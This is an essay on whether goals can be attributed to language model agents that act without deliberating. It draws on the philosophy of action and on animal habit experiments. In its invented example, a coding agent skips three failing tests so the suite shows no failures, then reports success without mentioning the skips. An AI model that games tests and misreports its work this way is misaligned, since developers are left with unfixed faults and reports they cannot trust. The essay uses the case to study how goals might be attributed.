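# Acting without deliberating and the attribution of goals to language model agents

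## Deliberation, goals and how a language model agent acts

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which software carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as editing a file or searching the web, and feeds the results back to the model. Companies sell these agents for programming, research and office work. People tend to describe them as they would a colleague, saying that an agent wanted to finish or was trying to get round a restriction. These descriptions attribute goals to the agent, and a goal is, at a minimum, an outcome that a system's actions are organised to bring about. People disagree about what else having a goal requires, most sharply when an agent completes a task of many steps without reasoning about what to aim at or which option to take. In a familiar picture of human action, a person considers the options, settles on an aim and then acts. Much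 of what language model agents do has no such stage, or none that anyone can find in the record. Similar problems arise in philosophy about skilled and habitual human action, and in psychology about animal behaviour.

### From tokens to tool calls

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with an integer that gives its place in the model's fixed vocabulary. The network converts these integers into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. It then produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token based on the scores. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. The software adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred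 passes.

This is why it helps to let a model write before it answers. Whatever it writes becomes input to every later pass, so a long problem can be spread over many passes. Visible reasoning, also known as chain of thought, is text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, this text contains a restatement of the question, attempts at a solution, checks on intermediate results, and abandoned approaches. OpenAI says the reasoning of its own models runs from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Neither company shows outsiders the raw text, and Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model. The reasoning is visible in the sense that someone with access could simply read it, which is not true of activations.

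Developers can turn off visible reasoning on many models, but not on the strongest recent ones. Claude Sonnet 5 runs without it on request, as do Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 unless the developer also requests one of the two highest effort levels. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return an error if a developer tries to turn it off. Similarly, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as accepting a reasoning effort of "none", but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Ordinary users have less choice than developers. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, reasoning can't be turned off for Opus 5 or Haiku 5.5 in the Claude app, although it can be through the programming interface.

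Even with reasoning switched on, a language model agent may act for stretches of a long run without writing any reasoning first. The effort levels in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* range from "max", at which Claude always reasons, to "low", at which it skips reasoning on simple tasks.

A model on its own produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that text into action. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls until the model returns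 a message, and control goes back to the user.

Codex sends the whole history again with every query, and the harness has no separate component that holds the agent's goal, apart from the user's request and any to-do list the model writes with a planning tool. Whatever keeps later steps directed at the same outcome as earlier ones must therefore come from the accumulated text or from the network that processes it. The loop ends when the model sends a closing message, whatever the message contains, and in the loop as Bolin describes it, no step compares the agent's report with the state of the files.

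### An invented example: the skipped tests

The following case is invented. A developer's program has a test suite of forty short checks, which run parts of the program and compare the results with what they should be. Three of the tests fail. The developer tells a coding agent, with reasoning switched off, to make the suite pass, but doesn't say how. The agent makes about ten tool calls. It lists the files, runs the suite, and opens the test file and the code it checks. Then it marks the three failing tests so that the testing software skips them, which leaves the faults in the program unfixed. It runs the suite again, and the output shows thirty-seven passes, three skips and no failures. In its closing message, the agent reports that the suite now passes but doesn't mention the skips.

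We can't tell from the log whether the agent had the goal of cheating, some other goal, or none. Its actions fit an aim of passing off undone work as done. They fit equally well if the agent had no aim of deceiving anyone and only wanted a test suite that shows no failures, which is more or less what the developer literally asked for. They also fit the absence of any goal, if adding a skip marker is just a response that training reinforced and that a failing test now triggers. The log contains about ten commands, their outputs and one message, and it would look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart would take further tests that change the situation or examine the inside of the model.

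The companies don't recommend coding with reasoning off. OpenAI suggests the "none" setting for voice applications, quick retrieval and classification, and medium effort or more for coding agents. The "none" setting is useful in the example because the agent writes nothing before it acts, so nobody can settle what it was trying to do by reading its prior reasoning.

### Deliberation, planning, intention and consciousness

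Deliberation is weighing options or reasons to settle what to do or what to aim at. Computer scientists who design agents often use the word more narrowly. *Practical Reasoning Agents* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013), a set of university lecture slides, divides practical reasoning into deliberation (deciding what state of affairs to achieve) and means-ends reasoning (deciding how to achieve it). The slides then split deliberation into two functions that a programmer could write. The first generates a set of options from the agent's current beliefs and intentions. The second chooses among those options and commits the agent to some of them.

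Means-ends reasoning, or planning, is ordering steps towards an end that is already fixed. The slides illustrate it with a robot arm and three blocks. Block A sits on block B, block C stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planning program takes this goal as given, without evaluating whether it is worthwhile, and works out six moves: take A off B, put A down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

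Writers use "deliberation" and "planning" in different ways, which can mislead. Aristotle's account of deliberation, as *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* summarises it, begins with a wish for some end and works back through the means to an action, which is planning in the lecture slides' terms. Deliberation and planning also overlap in practice, because choosing between means can require weighing them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes a traveller who already plans to fly home on Sunday and must get to the airport. The traveller weighs the speed and convenience of a taxi against the lower cost of a bus, without reconsidering the flight. This deliberation is only about means. Planning can also happen without deliberation, as when a planner takes the first workable sequence of actions it finds without weighing alternatives.

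An intention is a commitment to a course of action, often reached by deliberation, that guides later conduct and resists reconsideration. Wooldridge and colleagues distinguish intention from desire with an example from Bratman. Someone who merely wants to play basketball this afternoon still has to weigh that desire against others, whereas someone who intends to play normally stops deliberating and plays when the afternoon comes. Bratman argues that because deliberation takes time and other resources, it is useful to settle some things in advance and leave them settled. Even the decision to leave them settled is usually habitual. A person can therefore carry out an intention without deliberating at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives waving one's arm as an example of an intentional act with no earlier plan.

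An agent also does not intend everything it expects to follow from its intention. In another example from the lecture slides, a patient who intends to go to the dentist and expects pain does not thereby intend the pain. The same may be true in the example of the skipped tests. The agent misled the developer, but if its goal was a clean test report, misleading the developer need not have been part of that goal.

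We can ask whether an agent weighed its options, or had a goal, without first deciding whether it experiences anything. On the theory of action that most philosophers treat as standard, an action is intentional if the agent's mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, defenders of the theory point out that it does not require the agent to go through those states in conscious deliberation. Experienced drivers and jazz improvisers rarely do. Conversely, a chess program compares thousands of positions, and we need not suppose that it is aware of any of them.

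### Three senses of "without deliberating"

The statement that an agent acted without deliberating can mean three different things, and they need different evidence.

Acting without deliberating may mean acting *without written reasoning*, where the model produces tool calls and messages but no text that works through the problem. A complete log of the run shows whether this happened. The agent that skipped the tests acted without written reasoning because the developer had switched it off.

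An agent can also write at length and still act *without questioning the end*. It reasons about which file to open next or why the last command failed, but not about whether the outcome is the right one to pursue. Anthropic's documentation includes a progress note in which Claude records that some code fails to renew an expired login credential, and Claude then edits the file. The note is only about means. Suppose the agent in the example had run with reasoning on and had written that three tests were failing and that skip markers would clear the failures. Its reasoning would have contained a plan but no question about the end, and a reader would still not know whether the agent meant to cheat or was taking the request literally. Establishing that an agent did not question the end requires reading what it wrote, and an outsider who gets only a summary can miss the one sentence in which it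 did.

The strongest claim is that the agent acted without comparing options anywhere, in its text or in its activations. An empty reasoning log does not establish this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models select later outputs before producing the tokens that lead up to them, so at least some planning is unwritten. Whether models also compare options without writing the comparison down is a question about their internals. Scoring every token in the vocabulary at the end of each forward pass is not enough to count as deliberation, since a model would then be deliberating even when it completes a nursery rhyme. To weigh options, a model has to represent alternative courses of action, such as skipping the tests and repairing the program, and something about each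 has to affect which of them it takes.

A model can deliberate in one of these senses but not in another. It may compare options in its activations without writing anything, or write out a single course of action at length, step by step, without comparing it to any alternative. Only the absence of comparison anywhere would show that an agent had not deliberated at all.

### Why the answer matters, and three ways to reach it

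Suppose the developer now bars the agent from editing the test file. If its goal was a clean report, we should expect it to get the same result another way, perhaps by changing the settings so that the three tests never run. If it added the skip markers out of habit, there is much less reason to expect a substitute. This difference matters for safety because a misaligned objective, a goal that conflicts with what an AI system's developers or users intend, may carry over to tasks where nobody has thought to look for it, while a bad habit is probably more limited. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with such an objective could behave well as long as doing so served that objective. The difference also affects blame. People judge someone who meant to deceive them more harshly than someone who was careless, and if the agent had no goal, it is hard to see who could be blamed except the people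 who built, deployed or instructed it.

Arghal and colleagues also observe that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. Philosophers disagree about what such a method should look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the view that attributing mental states is appropriate whenever it yields successful predictions with the realist view that a system must have the right internal states with the right content. According to the encyclopedia, there is no obvious obstacle to attributing mental states to artificial systems on the predictive view, but on the realist view it is far from obvious that anyone is justified in doing so. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, divides accounts of AI agency in much the same way, into those based on patterns of behaviour and those that require real internal representations.

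This debate and the related experiments have produced three criteria for attributing goals. The first, interpretationism, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour. The best-known related idea is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. An interpretationist would ask which goal, if any, best explains everything the test-skipping agent does. The second, a behavioural criterion, attributes a goal based on what a system does across varied situations, and people can use it even if they disagree about what having a goal is. An investigator would run the agent many times with different obstacles and incentives. The third, a mechanistic criterion, looks for internal states that represent an outcome and cause the behaviour. An investigator would search the model's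 activations for a representation of a clean test report, or of a deceived developer, and then alter that representation to see whether the agent still used the skip marker.

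## Acting for a reason without deliberating

An agent that does not deliberate can have a goal by any of these criteria only if it is possible to act on a goal without deliberating. Philosophers have debated whether humans can do this, usually by asking whether they can act for a reason without deliberating. The reason for which someone acts is the consideration they act on, as when a person takes an umbrella because it looks like rain. Acting for a reason normally involves a goal (staying dry) and a belief that the action serves it. There can also be a reason for an action that is not the reason for which the person acts. For example, dark clouds are a reason to carry an umbrella even for someone who picked one up by mistake.

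A strong player in a game of blitz chess, with perhaps three minutes for all her moves, sees an undefended knight and takes it in under a second. A driver brakes when a child steps off the kerb. Another driver, who moved house last month, sets out for home thinking about a meeting and parks outside his old address. None of them stopped to weigh options. Most people would say that the chess player and the first driver acted for a reason, but would hesitate to say that the second driver turned into his old street for a reason.

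### The regress argument

In 2012 the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued that acting for a reason cannot always depend on deliberating. They took the argument up again in their book *In Praise of Desire*. They treat deliberation as something a person does, much as *Practical Deliberation Is Normative* defines it: a conscious, voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind. The argument runs as follows:

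1. Deliberating is a voluntary activity.

2. People perform voluntary activities for reasons, and deliberating is no exception.

3. Suppose that a person can do something for a reason only by first deliberating about whether to do it.

4. Then anyone who deliberates must already have deliberated about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about deliberating, and so on without end.

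5. Nobody has completed an endless series of deliberations, yet people do deliberate and do act for reasons. So the supposition in step 3 is false.

It follows that people can act for reasons through some process other than deliberation, and that this process is already at work whenever they deliberate. Arpaly and Schroeder think that once we accept that such processes exist, we will find them everywhere. Deliberation is then a tool for acting well in difficult circumstances, and people use it through the same capacities that let them act for reasons without it.

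The evidence for the first premise is fairly ordinary. *Deliberation* (2018), a blog post about the book, points out that we can choose whether to deliberate, that a boss can order an employee to do it, and that alcohol impairs it just as it impairs driving. The boss's order is better evidence than the effect of alcohol, because alcohol also blurs eyesight, and seeing isn't something we do voluntarily.

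The second premise is easier to doubt. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe allowed for intentional actions done "for no particular reason". If a train of deliberation could start for no reason, it would need no earlier deliberation and the regress would stop there. But this does not help much, because people often deliberate for a reason. Someone about to sign a lease notices how high the rent is and stops to think it over. The high rent is her reason for stopping to think, and she did not first deliberate about whether to stop. Much of the argument's support comes from examples like this. The regress shows that the other side can't explain them away by positing more deliberations.

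### Past, present and merely possible deliberation

Past deliberation cannot explain every case of acting for a reason. A defender of deliberation might say that a driver who brakes without thinking has a reason because she once decided, perhaps as a learner, to brake for pedestrians. Plenty of skilled behaviour does have a history like this. But the learner deliberated for a reason too, so she would have needed a still earlier deliberation, and a person's first deliberation has none before it. Requiring the driver to deliberate in the present makes the problem worse, because she would have to deliberate about braking, then about that deliberation, and so on, in the half second before she brakes.

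Merely possible deliberation is a more attractive candidate, since it doesn't require anything to have happened. On this view, the driver brakes for a reason because she would have chosen to brake if she had deliberated. Infinitely many possible deliberations are not absurd in the way that infinitely many actual ones are. But Arpaly and Schroeder hold that this version also fails, and the problem seems to be the order of explanation. The imagined deliberation could make the braking reasonable only if she would have conducted it for reasons. On this view, that depends on yet another imagined deliberation, so the series never reaches one that is reasonable independently of the others.

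Appealing to possible deliberation also gives the wrong answer in some cases. Silverstein describes a person with an extreme fear of fire who hears an alarm, panics and sprints for the nearest exit. Deliberating would also have led the person to conclude that they should leave, but it was panic that caused the sprint.

The last way to stop the regress is to say that everything done for a reason requires prior deliberation except deliberating itself. This position is consistent and ends the regress after one step. According to *Deliberation*, Arpaly and Schroeder reply that deliberating is a paradigm of acting for a reason and that nothing suggests other actions are different. Their reply challenges the exemption but doesn't refute it. A reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the regress argument "somewhat inconclusive", and the exemption is probably the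 best ground for that verdict. Still, anyone who defends the exemption needs to explain why a person can start thinking in response to a reason without deliberating first, but can't switch on a light that way.

Also, if deliberation is by definition voluntary, the regress argument doesn't rule out that people involuntarily weigh options before every act done for a reason. Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this and deny that such weighing is deliberation. The argument therefore can't settle whether acting for a reason requires some comparison of alternatives within the agent.

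### Ryle on intelligent action

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle had used a similar regress in a 1945 lecture about intelligence. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) attacks the doctrine that behaviour is intelligent only because inner acts of considering propositions, especially rules, accompany it. He points out that people can consider a rule intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act owed its intelligence to an earlier one, no intelligent act could begin. Ryle adds a second regress, which starts from the fact that a person who has considered a rule must still apply it to the case. If applying it takes a further act of considering, the person must then apply the result of that act too.

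Ryle illustrates this with chess. A stupid player could memorize every maxim a clever opponent taught him and still play badly, because he wouldn't see which maxim fitted the position or how to apply it. Ryle concludes that doing something intelligently is doing one thing in a certain way, rather than doing it and also performing a separate mental act.

Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, describes the replies to Ryle's regress argument. Ian Gallie argued in 1948 that Ryle faced a dilemma. If Ryle was attacking a definition, on which the intelligence of a practical act just consists in its dependence on an intelligent mental act, he succeeded, but against a view too silly to need refuting. If he was attacking the factual claim that practical acts are intelligent only when they result from intelligent thinking, that claim need not apply to the thinking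 itself, so no regress begins. Jerry Fodor and later Jason Stanley developed the same reply, with automatic mechanisms setting the intelligent thinking in motion. Stanley also accused Ryle of attacking a straw man. Kremer answers that charge by identifying philosophers, including G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing, who held something very like the doctrine Ryle attacked.

The historical evidence shows that Ryle had real opponents, but it doesn't refute the appeal to automatic mechanisms. That appeal is an earlier form of the exemption for deliberation, and it has a similar problem. If an automatic mechanism can bring the right maxim to a player's mind at the right moment, it's hard to see why one couldn't bring her hand to the right piece. Anyone who escapes Ryle's regress this way has already accepted that a process can pick out what is relevant without prior thought.

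### Korsgaard's demand for reflection

The regress does not remove the worry behind Christine Korsgaard's case for reflection. She borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a man has been conditioned to put a coin in whatever is in front of him whenever he wants a drink and believes that the object is a pencil sharpener. His desire and belief cause his action without making sense of it. If he had been conditioned to respond to drinks machines instead, he would do the right thing, but just as blindly, and for Korsgaard he would be no more rational, because he would still not recognise for himself that the belief and the desire give him a reason. On her view, a person acts for a reason only if she recognises a consideration as a reason and this recognition moves her to act. Philosophers call this the guidance condition. When it is not met, Korsgaard thinks, the action is produced by states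 inside the person and is not the person's own.

The guidance condition requires less than deliberation, since someone can recognise a reason instantly without comparing options. But Peter Railton showed in 2004 that it leads to a regress as well. If a belief and a desire can simply happen to a person, so can the thought that they amount to a reason, and conditioning could instil that thought as easily as it instilled the behaviour with the coin. To rule this out, the person would have to recognise that her recognition was a response to a reason, and the same doubt would arise about that second recognition.

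Korsgaard responds to this threat by appealing to constitutive principles, which guide anyone who is engaged in an activity at all. Someone who isn't trying to move through the water isn't swimming, while someone who tries but only splashes about is swimming badly. In the same way, anyone who acts is trying to take the means to her ends, and she doesn't need a further reason to follow that principle. But if following it requires her to recognise it as a reason, the regress starts again. If it doesn't, a person can be guided by a principle, actively and not by luck, without reflecting on it. It is then unclear why she can't be guided by an ordinary reason in the same way.

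A defender of the guidance condition could accept that principles and reasons work differently. But Korsgaard introduced the condition to exclude accidental correctness, and a person's tendency to judge the right things to be reasons might be as accidental as the conditioned man's success with a drinks machine. Excluding such accidents seems to me too much to ask of the condition as a general requirement. Her worry remains, though, because something must still distinguish people who respond to reasons from people who have merely been conditioned.

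Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn gives us another reason to think the condition is too demanding. Huck protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, from the slave-catchers, even though he believes that Jim is someone's property. Arpaly and Schroeder say that Huck acts on a desire that everybody be treated with respect. If so, he acts for a good reason that he doesn't endorse on reflection. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Huck can also be read differently, and may only have wanted never to hand over a friend. On either reading, he has a reason that he hasn't approved on reflection.

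Some philosophers try to keep what is right in Korsgaard's view while requiring less of the agent. David Velleman, in *Discussion on the Possibility of Practical Reason*, distinguishes acting from a motive, which need not involve any reason, from responding to something as a justification. For the person fleeing the alarm, the alarm is a good reason to leave, and awareness of it causes the flight, but in the panic the person is not moved by the fact that it justifies leaving. Silverstein proposes that a person can respond to a consideration's force as a justification without representing the consideration as a reason, that is, without applying the concept of a reason to it. This removes the reflective step that caused the regress. Silverstein concedes that the proposal works only with a reductive account of reasons, one that explains what a reason is in other terms.

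Kieran Setiya goes further and argues that someone can act for a reason without thinking it justifies the action. In his example, a man runs out of a burning house in his underwear, leaving his family inside, and admits that the danger to himself doesn't justify running. The danger is still the reason for which he ran. Silverstein objects that Setiya doesn't explain why the creatures that can act for reasons are also the ones it makes sense to criticise for acting on bad ones.

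Railton's own answer is that the agent is the organised whole made up of her beliefs and desires, not a manager who stands over them and approves them. When they work together properly, that is her acting. His account of fluent agency extends this to deliberation, which is itself a skill. A person who deliberates well has to notice what matters and sense when she has thought enough, and she can't deliberate about all of that. The weak spot is the word "properly", because panic might count as a malfunction, but the habit that took the driver to his old street was working as habits normally do.

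### Frankfurt's wanton

Harry Frankfurt's account of the wanton in a 1971 essay might seem to support Korsgaard. A wanton has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it to act. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One doesn't want to act on his craving, so when he gives in he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The other, the wanton, may also have desires that conflict with his craving, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt holds that the wanton is not a person, because it doesn't want any particular desire to move it to act.

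Yet Frankfurt allows that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants. The wanton addict could weigh up two dealers. He deliberates and has a goal, but he has no stake in which goal prevails. So the example distinguishes persons from other agents, but it doesn't support the idea that acting for a reason requires deliberation. Acting without deliberation also doesn't make someone a wanton. The driver who brakes for the child may care a great deal about being a careful driver without thinking about it at that moment. Frankfurt later moved even further from Korsgaard. According to Silverstein, Frankfurt wrote in 2004 that a person can make choices and decisions without engaging reason at all.

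### Skilled action: Dreyfus and McDowell

Hubert Dreyfus thought that philosophers overrate thinking even where people act at their best. In what he called absorbed coping, an expert responds directly to the situation. *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes* (Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues, 2011) quotes his description of this as "attractive and repulsive forces drawing appropriate activity out of an active body". Fast chess was one of his favourite examples. He and his brother Stuart described a test in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. Kaplan still did better in their games than his opponent, a slightly weaker master.

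The test suggests that a strong player doesn't need conscious analysis for every good move. However, it involved only one player, who may still have compared moves unconsciously while adding numbers.

In an exchange that began in the mid-2000s, John McDowell replied that Dreyfus had confused rationality with detached reflection. A person can use concepts in acting without any separate act of thinking. The blitz player knows that she is taking the knight, and if asked why, she can answer that it was undefended. Dreyfus objected that she has to leave the flow of the game to answer, and that her answer may then be a reconstruction. Experts do sometimes confabulate when they explain what they did, which supports his objection, but a person who is wrong about her reason can still have acted for one.

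Neither man thinks that the player must deliberate. But Dreyfus's view is awkward for Arpaly and Schroeder, because if forces in the situation draw the move out of her, it is doubtful that she made it for a reason. Later writers have mostly taken less extreme views. Dow (2017), in *Just doing what I do*, argues that experts in flow remain aware of themselves as acting, though not explicitly. Bergamin (2017) defends Dreyfus but grants that highly trained experts don't act purely automatically, and calls their action spontaneous. According to *Bodily minded skill* (2026), people in flow act just as intentionally as others who achieve the same result, and deserve as much credit.

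### Plans that cut deliberation short

On Bratman's account, a plan also rules out options that conflict with it. In his example, a traveller who already plans to fly home on Sunday can turn down a dinner invitation for that evening without weighing its attractions. On Sunday she leaves without deliberating again, for reasons she considered days earlier.

She deliberated earlier, so her departure isn't by itself an example of acting for a reason without deliberating. The more telling part of Bratman's account concerns when to reconsider. News of a strike at the airport should make her reconsider, while news of a new café there should not. If she had to deliberate about whether each item deserved deliberation, the plan would save her no effort. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) describes the difficulty as reopening deliberation when, and only when, one's earlier judgment or intention has turned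 out not to deserve trust. People must mostly manage this through habits of attention, which can be good or bad. The driver who ended up at his old address had a perfectly good intention to go home, but he failed to notice that he wasn't carrying it out.

### Which processes are good enough

So a person can act for a reason without deliberating. But a suitable belief and desire can also cause behavior that isn't done for a reason. Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could be if he loosened his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken. His desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they cause it, but he doesn't let go for a reason.

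Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. To exclude cases like the climber's, they require that the person's attitudes cause the action because those attitudes make sense of it, not through a side effect such as a fit of nerves. They also distinguish habit from desire, and attribute much of what addicts do to habit. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts this account of addiction, since people can usually overcome a tic once they notice it but can't overcome an addiction that way.

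Ryle distinguishes drill, which produces automatisms like the tricks of a circus seal, from training, which produces someone who can judge her own performance and who notices and corrects mistakes. On these accounts, the right kind of process responds to the considerations for and against the action, so that different considerations would have led to a different action.

The blitz player passes the test, because she would probably have left the knight alone if a bishop on the far side of the board had been guarding it. The braking driver is harder to classify, because one press of the pedal looks the same whether it comes from skill or fright. A skilled driver would ease off for a plastic bag, or swerve if a lorry were close behind and the next lane were clear. A driver whose leg jerked in alarm would do neither, so her braking would be closer to the flight from the fire alarm.

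The driver's turn into his old street was not done for a reason. He wanted to get home and knew where he lived, and he could have given the new address at any junction, but none of this affected the turn. Psychologists look for a similar insensitivity in experiments on habit by changing the value of an outcome and seeing whether the response persists. When the driver notices where he is, he says that he wasn't thinking. He doesn't give a reason that he now rejects, as he might if he had acted on an out-of-date belief about the way home, stored alongside the correct one. Yet on the same journey he had reasons for stopping at red lights and keeping his distance from the car in front, and he acted for those reasons even though his mind was on the meeting throughout.

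## How habits are told apart from goal pursuit

The driver who ended up at his old address could say afterwards that he hadn't been thinking, but a rat can't explain why it presses a lever, so psychologists need another way to find out whether an animal acts in order to get something. Their main method is to change either what an action's outcome is worth or whether the action still produces it, and see whether the animal's behaviour changes too. This requires neither a report from the animal nor evidence that it deliberated, so people have begun to consider the method for language models.

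### Outcome devaluation

An outcome devaluation experiment has three stages. First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Next, with the lever out of reach, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following a meal with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing. A rat that was pressing to get the food should press less, because it no longer wants the food. If pressing is a habit that the lever triggers because pressing once produced food, the rat should press about as much as before.

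The test has to be run without the food, because if the devalued food followed each press, it would punish pressing, and even a rat that knew nothing about what the lever produced would soon stop. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) report in *Hierarchical Action Control* that even heavily trained animals stop quickly when the devalued food arrives. Without the food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is no longer worth having.

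A rat might also press a lever less because it has recently been ill. To rule this out, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing the lever and another regardless of what they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food and the other to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in the test, and further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. On the older stimulus-response theory, food strengthens the tendency to press but the rat stores nothing about the food itself, so the two groups should have pressed equally. Because they didn't, the rats must have stored something about which food the lever produced.

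Long training can remove the effect. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had made a hundred rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, whereas rats that had made five hundred pressed about as much as controls. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed in some rats and habitual in others. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because a rat pressing at a steady rate no longer experiences how its food varies with its pressing, and so loses track of the connection, not because of the amount of training itself. Consistent with this, even brief training favours habits if pressing faster earns hardly any more food.

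Later results show that the length of training is a poor guide to whether a response is a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that pressed less for alcohol after free access to it, both after fifty training sessions and after more than a hundred. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, by contrast, reports a kind of learning that is insensitive to devaluation from the start. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026), de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining and failed each time.

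An animal that keeps pressing a lever after the food it earns has been devalued isn't necessarily acting from habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that the inference rests on finding no difference between these animals and controls, and that a confused or forgetful animal would also show none, as would one that failed to combine what it knew with what it wanted. Experimenters can at least check that the food lost its appeal. The rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* kept pressing after devaluation but went to the food tray less often than controls, so they evidently wanted the food less.

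### Planners, stored values and a scheme in between

Reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward, offers an account of how the two kinds of rat differ. Suppose pressing yields food with probability 0.8 and the food is worth 10. Pressing is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. A model-based system, or planner, stores the probability and the worth separately and multiplies them when it chooses. A model-free system stores only the 8, learned from the rewards that followed earlier presses. Devaluation cuts the worth of the food to 0. The planner now computes 0.8 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press, but the model-free system still has its stored 8, so it presses.

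A model-free system revises a stored value only by acting and seeing what follows. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out the standard rule, which for a single press with nothing after it reduces to this:

new value = old value + η × (reward − old value)

Here η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, one press without food lowers the stored value from 8 to 8 + 0.1 × (0 − 8) = 7.2, whether or not the experimenter has spoiled the food. A model-free rat will therefore press less and less during the test, but its pressing will decline no faster than a control rat's. This is why experimenters compare groups instead of just looking for a decline.

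The successor representation has features of both systems. For each situation, it stores how much time the system can expect to spend in every later situation, and it stores the value of those situations separately. In the lever example, it stores the 0.8 and multiplies it by the food's current value, so it passes the devaluation test without stepping through what would happen after a press.

A planner and a successor representation respond differently when the route to the food changes. Suppose pressing a lever opens the door to a compartment that contains food eight times in ten. The experimenter then puts the rat straight into the compartment several times, and the compartment is always empty. A planner combines "pressing leads to the compartment" with "the compartment is empty" and stops pressing the lever. A successor representation keeps predicting food from the lever until the system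 has made the whole journey again, starting with the lever press. The figures below leave out the discount that these models usually apply to later rewards.

| System | After training | Food made worthless | Compartment found empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 × 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 × 10 = 0 |
| Stored action value | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Successor representation | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

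Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) write in *Navigation through the complex world* that the successor representation responds quickly in simple devaluation experiments but slowly when the consequences of actions change. An animal can therefore be sensitive to an outcome's value without simulating any future, so passing the devaluation test is evidence of a goal but not of deliberation. The evidence that rats sometimes deliberate comes from mazes, where inexperienced rats at a difficult junction turn towards one path and then the other before choosing. Mugan and colleagues report that this behaviour disappears after extensive experience and returns when the experimenter changes which turn leads to food without signalling the change.

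Failing the test doesn't rule out planning. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues) cites work in which three artificial agents designed to be model-based, including DeepMind's MuZero, failed to adapt when the rewards in their environment changed. An agent can have a model of its environment and still not update or use it correctly.

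### Contingency degradation and Heyes and Dickinson's conditions

Contingency degradation changes whether pressing affects the rat's chance of getting food, without making the food less attractive. Psychologists measure the contingency as the probability of the outcome given the action minus its probability without the action, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* writes as ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|∼A). If food follows a press with probability 0.8 and never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.8. The experimenter then starts delivering food with the same probability in periods when the rat hasn't pressed. A press is still followed by food eight times in ten, but ΔP is now 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so a rat that presses in order to get food no longer has a reason to. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and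 goals*, animals typically press less. Since free food also makes a rat less hungry, careful experimenters use two actions that earn different foods and give only one of the foods for free.

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these two tests into conditions for calling an animal's act intentional. The act must depend on a belief that it brings about the outcome and a desire for that outcome, and the belief and desire must combine rationally to produce the act. Changing the contingency tests the belief, and changing the value of the food tests the desire. *GOALIATH*, a psychological theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion, but suggests that a definition of goals may not need this much theory. Beliefs and desires in this sense need not be conscious. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020)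 treats belief-like states as tracking what is probable and desire-like states as tracking what is valuable, and allows that either may be implicit.

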